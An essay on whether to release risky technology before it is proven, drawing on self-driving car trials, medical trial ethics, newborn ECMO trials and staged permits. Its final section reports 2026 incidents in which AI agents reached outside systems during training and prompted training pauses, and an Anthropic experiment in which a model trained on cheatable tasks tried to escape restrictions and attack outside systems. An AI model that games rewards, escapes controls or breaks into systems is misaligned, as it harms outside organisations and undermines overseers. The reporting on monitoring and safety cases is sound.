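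### The deaths that delay causes

In 2016, Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road-safety regulator, argued against waiting for perfect self-driving cars. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, he noted that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die while the country waited.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their model adds up road deaths year by year in 500 scenarios, which differ in when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve. One reason to release the cars early is that they should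 improve sooner if they are on the road.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that releasing autonomous vehicles early, rather than waiting, could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Waiting did not lead to fewer long-term deaths in any of the scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

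A much simpler model shows where such numbers come from. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads, close to the 40,200 that the National Safety Council projected for 2016, according to *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). Automated cars start out 10 per cent safer than human drivers and improve by five percentage points a year until they are 90 per cent safer. Their share of all driving grows by two points a year. The lives saved in any year are then

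40,000 × (automated share of driving) × (how much safer the cars are).

Under the stricter policy, the cars arrive ten years later and start out 75 per cent safer, but their share grows and their safety improves at the same pace.

| Policy | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Release now | 308,000 |
| Release after ten years | 151,000 |
| Release now, then a five-year ban after the third year | 207,000 |
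| Release now, then an eight-year ban after the third year | 155,000 |

Only about 20,000 of the 308,000 lives are saved in the first ten years, when the cars are few and not much safer than people. The rest are saved later, because the early start leads to a larger fleet. The argument for early release therefore depends on the early cars keeping public support. In this example, a ban would have to last eight or nine years to cancel the advantage, which suggests that the argument can hold even after a fairly serious setback.

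The assumption that somebody can tell when the cars are 10 per cent safer is harder to defend. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming a 10 per cent reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator applying the permissive policy would have to release the cars to find out whether they met the standard. Some might turn out to be worse than human drivers, a possibility that the comparison between 10 and 75 per cent leaves out.

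Waymo has since made the choice look less stark, because its cars were much more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers by the time they drove in large numbers. Waymo's own benchmark implies that its cars have about 53 fewer injury crashes a month than human drivers would have over the same distance, so halting the whole service for a year might lead to some 600 more injury crashes.

Delay can hurt people in elder care too. If a care home has too few carers to get a woman out of bed, she loses strength and may develop pressure sores. A lifting robot should be judged against the care she would otherwise get, which may be worse than a skilled carer's.

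### People who never agreed

The opposing view is consistent with this arithmetic. Suppose a new fleet is equally likely to be half as deadly as human drivers or twice as deadly, and nobody knows which. Human driving now results in about 12 deaths per billion miles. A billion-mile trial of the fleet would result in either six deaths or 24. The average is 15, three more than with human drivers. If the fleet turns out to be the safer kind and replaces all human driving, it will save about 20,000 lives a year.

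Someone who only counts lives would run the trial. But a pedestrian in the trial city faces, on average, a 25 per cent higher risk from these cars than from the drivers they replace, and she would get the same benefits by living in another city and waiting. The passengers chose to ride and the company hopes to profit, but she neither agreed to the risk nor stands to profit from it.

A supporter of early trials can answer that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, including drunk drivers and teenagers still learning. That answer is good when self-driving cars are already safer, because pedestrians then face less risk and are not being sacrificed. It is much weaker when nobody knows how safe the cars are. The two sides therefore disagree most about the early trials, from which developers also have the most to learn.

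Watching the results and stopping early narrows the disagreement. After 300 million miles, the more dangerous fleet would have killed about seven people and the safer one about two, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Stopping there would cut the extra deaths in the bad case from 12 to fewer than four. It would also keep most of the benefit in the good case, so a developer has little justification for refusing to set such a limit.

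### Accidents that ended a company's trials

Even someone who cares only about the total number of lives saved has a reason to be cautious, because an accident can stop the trials that were meant to save lives.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed, but she had been watching a television programme on her phone.

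Uber stopped all its road tests, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The company returned to public roads in Pittsburgh nine months later, on a much smaller scale, and sold its self-driving unit to Aurora at the end of 2020. The unit was losing a lot of money, so the accident probably wasn't the only reason for the sale.

Cruise lost its place faster. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were an unreasonable risk and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said Cruise hadn't at first shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise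 then stopped driverless service across the country, and General Motors, its owner, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending about $10 billion.

Both cases support the claim that one bad accident can end a company's learning, though each involved more than bad luck. Uber had relied on a single bored person to prevent crashes, and Cruise lost the regulator's trust by leaving out information. Neither accident ended the whole industry's trials. Waymo kept driving after both, and it kept its permit after one of its cars was later involved in a fatal crash. Rivals learned much less from Uber's and Cruise's experience than they could have, because companies rarely share their data.

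A regulator can also stop only the part of the work that has gone wrong. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on purpose. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. But Waymo had paused freeway rides in May to fix this problem, and the DMV acted because the fix hadn't worked.

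Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to freeways. Meanwhile, it can test there with specialists behind the wheel, and Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that its taxis still run on surface streets. So the company loses driverless experience only on freeways. The restriction is far better for learning than what happened to Cruise, and it protects the construction workers just as well.

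### How medicine permits experiments on people

Doctors have faced this dispute for much longer than engineers, and they have agreed on conditions under which an experiment may put people at risk.

The first is uncertainty about which treatment is better. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that this uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group, a state he called clinical equipoise. A doctor with a hunch may still assign patients at random, but nobody may do so if the profession already knows that one treatment is worse.

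The patient must also agree to join the trial after hearing what might go wrong, and may leave at any time. If she can't decide for herself, someone else must decide with her interests in mind. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, the search for knowledge must never come before the rights and interests of the people in a trial.

New drugs then go through phases. The first typically involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and is meant to identify harmful doses. Later phases enrol hundreds and then thousands of patients, and each depends on the results of the one before. Drug developers used this kind of staged release long before anyone tried it with cars.

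During a large medical trial, an independent committee checks the results and can stop the trial early. It can't stop at the first difference that looks significant, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If two treatments are equally good and the committee checks five times, accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. Many trials therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as a difference that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials. This protects future patients from a wrong answer, but some people in the trial continue to get what looks like the worse treatment.

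A company running driving trials can adopt the same phases and stopping rules, but it can't ask every pedestrian in San Francisco for consent. An elected government can agree on their behalf, but this is weaker than personal consent because the decision also binds people who voted against the government. In a care home, a company can ask most residents or their families individually.

### The newborn trial

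In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial on newborns with failing lungs, designed to expose as few babies as possible to the worse treatment. The standard treatment was a ventilator and drugs. The new one, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), drew blood out of the baby, added oxygen and pumped it back, so that the lungs could rest. Bartlett's team had already used ECMO on babies it expected to die, and many had lived.

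An ordinary trial would have given each treatment to half the babies. The team instead used a method called randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Each draw decides which treatment the next baby gets. If a baby lives, the team adds a ball for the treatment that baby had. If a baby dies, it adds one for the other treatment. Later babies therefore become more likely to get the better treatment.

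The first baby drew ECMO and lived, which raised the odds of drawing ECMO to two to one for the second. The second baby drew the standard treatment and died, which raised the odds to three to one for the third. The next ten babies all got ECMO and lived.

Eleven babies had survived on ECMO and one had died without it. If the treatments were equally good, and exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die whatever the doctors did, the chance that it would be the one on standard treatment was one in 12, or about 8 per cent. That is too high to meet the usual standard of proof. Because the odds of being assigned each treatment changed during the trial, statisticians argued for years about which calculation was right. One baby's death also can't show how well standard treatment usually works, since that baby may have been unusually ill.

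Some critics wanted more evidence from the trial, while others thought the team had been too ready to experiment. If the doctors already believed that ECMO saved lives, they arguably had no right to choose even one baby's treatment at random.

Two Boston hospitals ran another trial, planning to assign babies to treatments at random until four had died on either one. Four of ten died on standard treatment and none of nine on ECMO. The doctors then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, and 19 lived. This trial also caused a dispute, partly because the researchers asked for consent only from parents whose babies were assigned to ECMO, and the other parents didn't know their children were in an experiment.

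British doctors still weren't convinced that such an expensive and invasive treatment was worthwhile, so they ran a conventional trial with 185 babies. Its monitoring committee stopped recruitment early. In the results published in 1996, 30 of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO had died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to standard care. If the standard-care group had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 fewer babies would have died.

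Bartlett's design protected the babies in his own trial, but it left so little data on the alternative treatment that other doctors had reason to repeat the experiment. The toothbrushing algorithm avoided that problem by continuing to try both options. Doing the same in Bartlett's trial would have persuaded British doctors sooner, but it would have required giving more dying babies the alternative treatment.

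### Rules that ration trials

Regulators of driverless cars and medical AI now write such compromises into permits. Three American examples differ in what a developer must show before it gets more freedom.

| Rule | Starting point | What allows more freedom | What takes it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's driverless permits | A safety driver in the car | Test miles and a documented safety argument | Limits on place, speed, weather or fleet size, or loss of the permit |
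| Advance approval of changes to medical AI | A device with an approved plan for changes | Each new version passes the tests in the plan | A change outside the plan may need a new application |
| Utah's prescription renewals | A doctor checks the AI's early decisions | A set number of checked renewals | The state can end the agreement |

California adopted its current rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

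The mileage is far too low to prove much. By the figures in Kalra and Paddock's report, fifty thousand miles without an injury would rule out only injury rates at least about 78 times the human rate. Most of the protection has to come from the safety case, which the DMV relies on judgement to assess. A commercial permit requires the DMV to find no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define the term, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary. The lack of a definition lets officials weigh the drawbacks of delay, but it also makes their decisions hard to predict.

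The rules opened California to heavy driverless trucks for the first time. By August, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies permitted to test them (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued the DMV over the rules. A state law signed in September adds further requirements for remote operators and for dealing with emergency crews. Most of it won't apply until July 2028 (The Legal 500, 2026, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*).

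The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the maker of medical software to get new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety, which is a problem for any system that keeps learning. A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the agency published detailed guidance two years later. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests that each new version must pass, and the risks. For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds a stated share of the strokes in a fixed set of test cases.

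This lets the maker improve the program in batches, with evidence about each version, without filing a new application each time. It doesn't let the program experiment on patients. The maker also has to foresee the change, and Waymo's school-bus fault shows that an update to one part of a system can affect another in ways nobody foresaw. California's rules focus less on the software itself. A company must get its permit modified for any of seven kinds of change, such as a different level of automation or different days of operation.

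Utah lets AI make real decisions sooner, but only easy ones. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system can renew doctors' prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The agreement excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention disorders, and injections. A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can renew drugs in that class by itself.

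By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would show that the error rate is below 1.2 per cent. That is enough to catch a system that often ignores drug interactions, but not to detect a fatal mistake that happens once in 10,000 renewals. The reviewing doctor also sees only the decision, not what happens to the patient three months later. The state argues mainly that delay may also harm people, who can run out of blood-pressure tablets while they wait for a renewal. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the agreement doesn't remove any federal requirement.

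### Training pauses after software agents reached outside systems

In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached computer systems outside their tests, and both companies restricted their training. It had seemed that a system learning to write software could fail thousands of times without hurting anyone.

After its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research work that could execute code or reach the internet. It resumed each part of this work once it met new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

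OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October after tightening its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Like the pedestrian in a trial city, those organisations had never agreed to take part.

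Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar account. The company paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed with closer monitoring, but some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for human review. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision the company described as independent of any incidents.

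These pauses lasted weeks, whereas Uber's lasted nine months and Cruise never recovered. But some burdens are permanent. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which protects outsiders but makes practice less like the work that many agents will do. This is some support for the first view, since software learns more slowly once its mistakes can reach other people.

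An experiment by Anthropic bears on whether practising where mistakes do little harm makes a model careless. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which it could score well by cheating. In simulated tests afterwards, the model tried to escape its restrictions and attack outside systems to complete its task. It hadn't behaved nearly as badly before that training. The harm came from faulty rewards, which designers can correct if they notice them. In a review that spring, Anthropic had withdrawn more than a tenth of its training tasks for various faults, and it admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

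Both companies are moving towards the kind of argument that California requires from car makers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would each be able to veto a run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody answered a serious alert in time. These managers would all work for the developer, whereas the committee that stops a medical trial is independent. Outside checks by the research groups METR and Redwood Research have been useful, finding weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed these weaknesses, but they hadn't verified this.

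A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that when OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry at the end of November, one reason it gave was the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause. California's permit rules already reduce this disadvantage for developers of driverless cars, because rivals must complete the same stages before they can operate without a safety driver.
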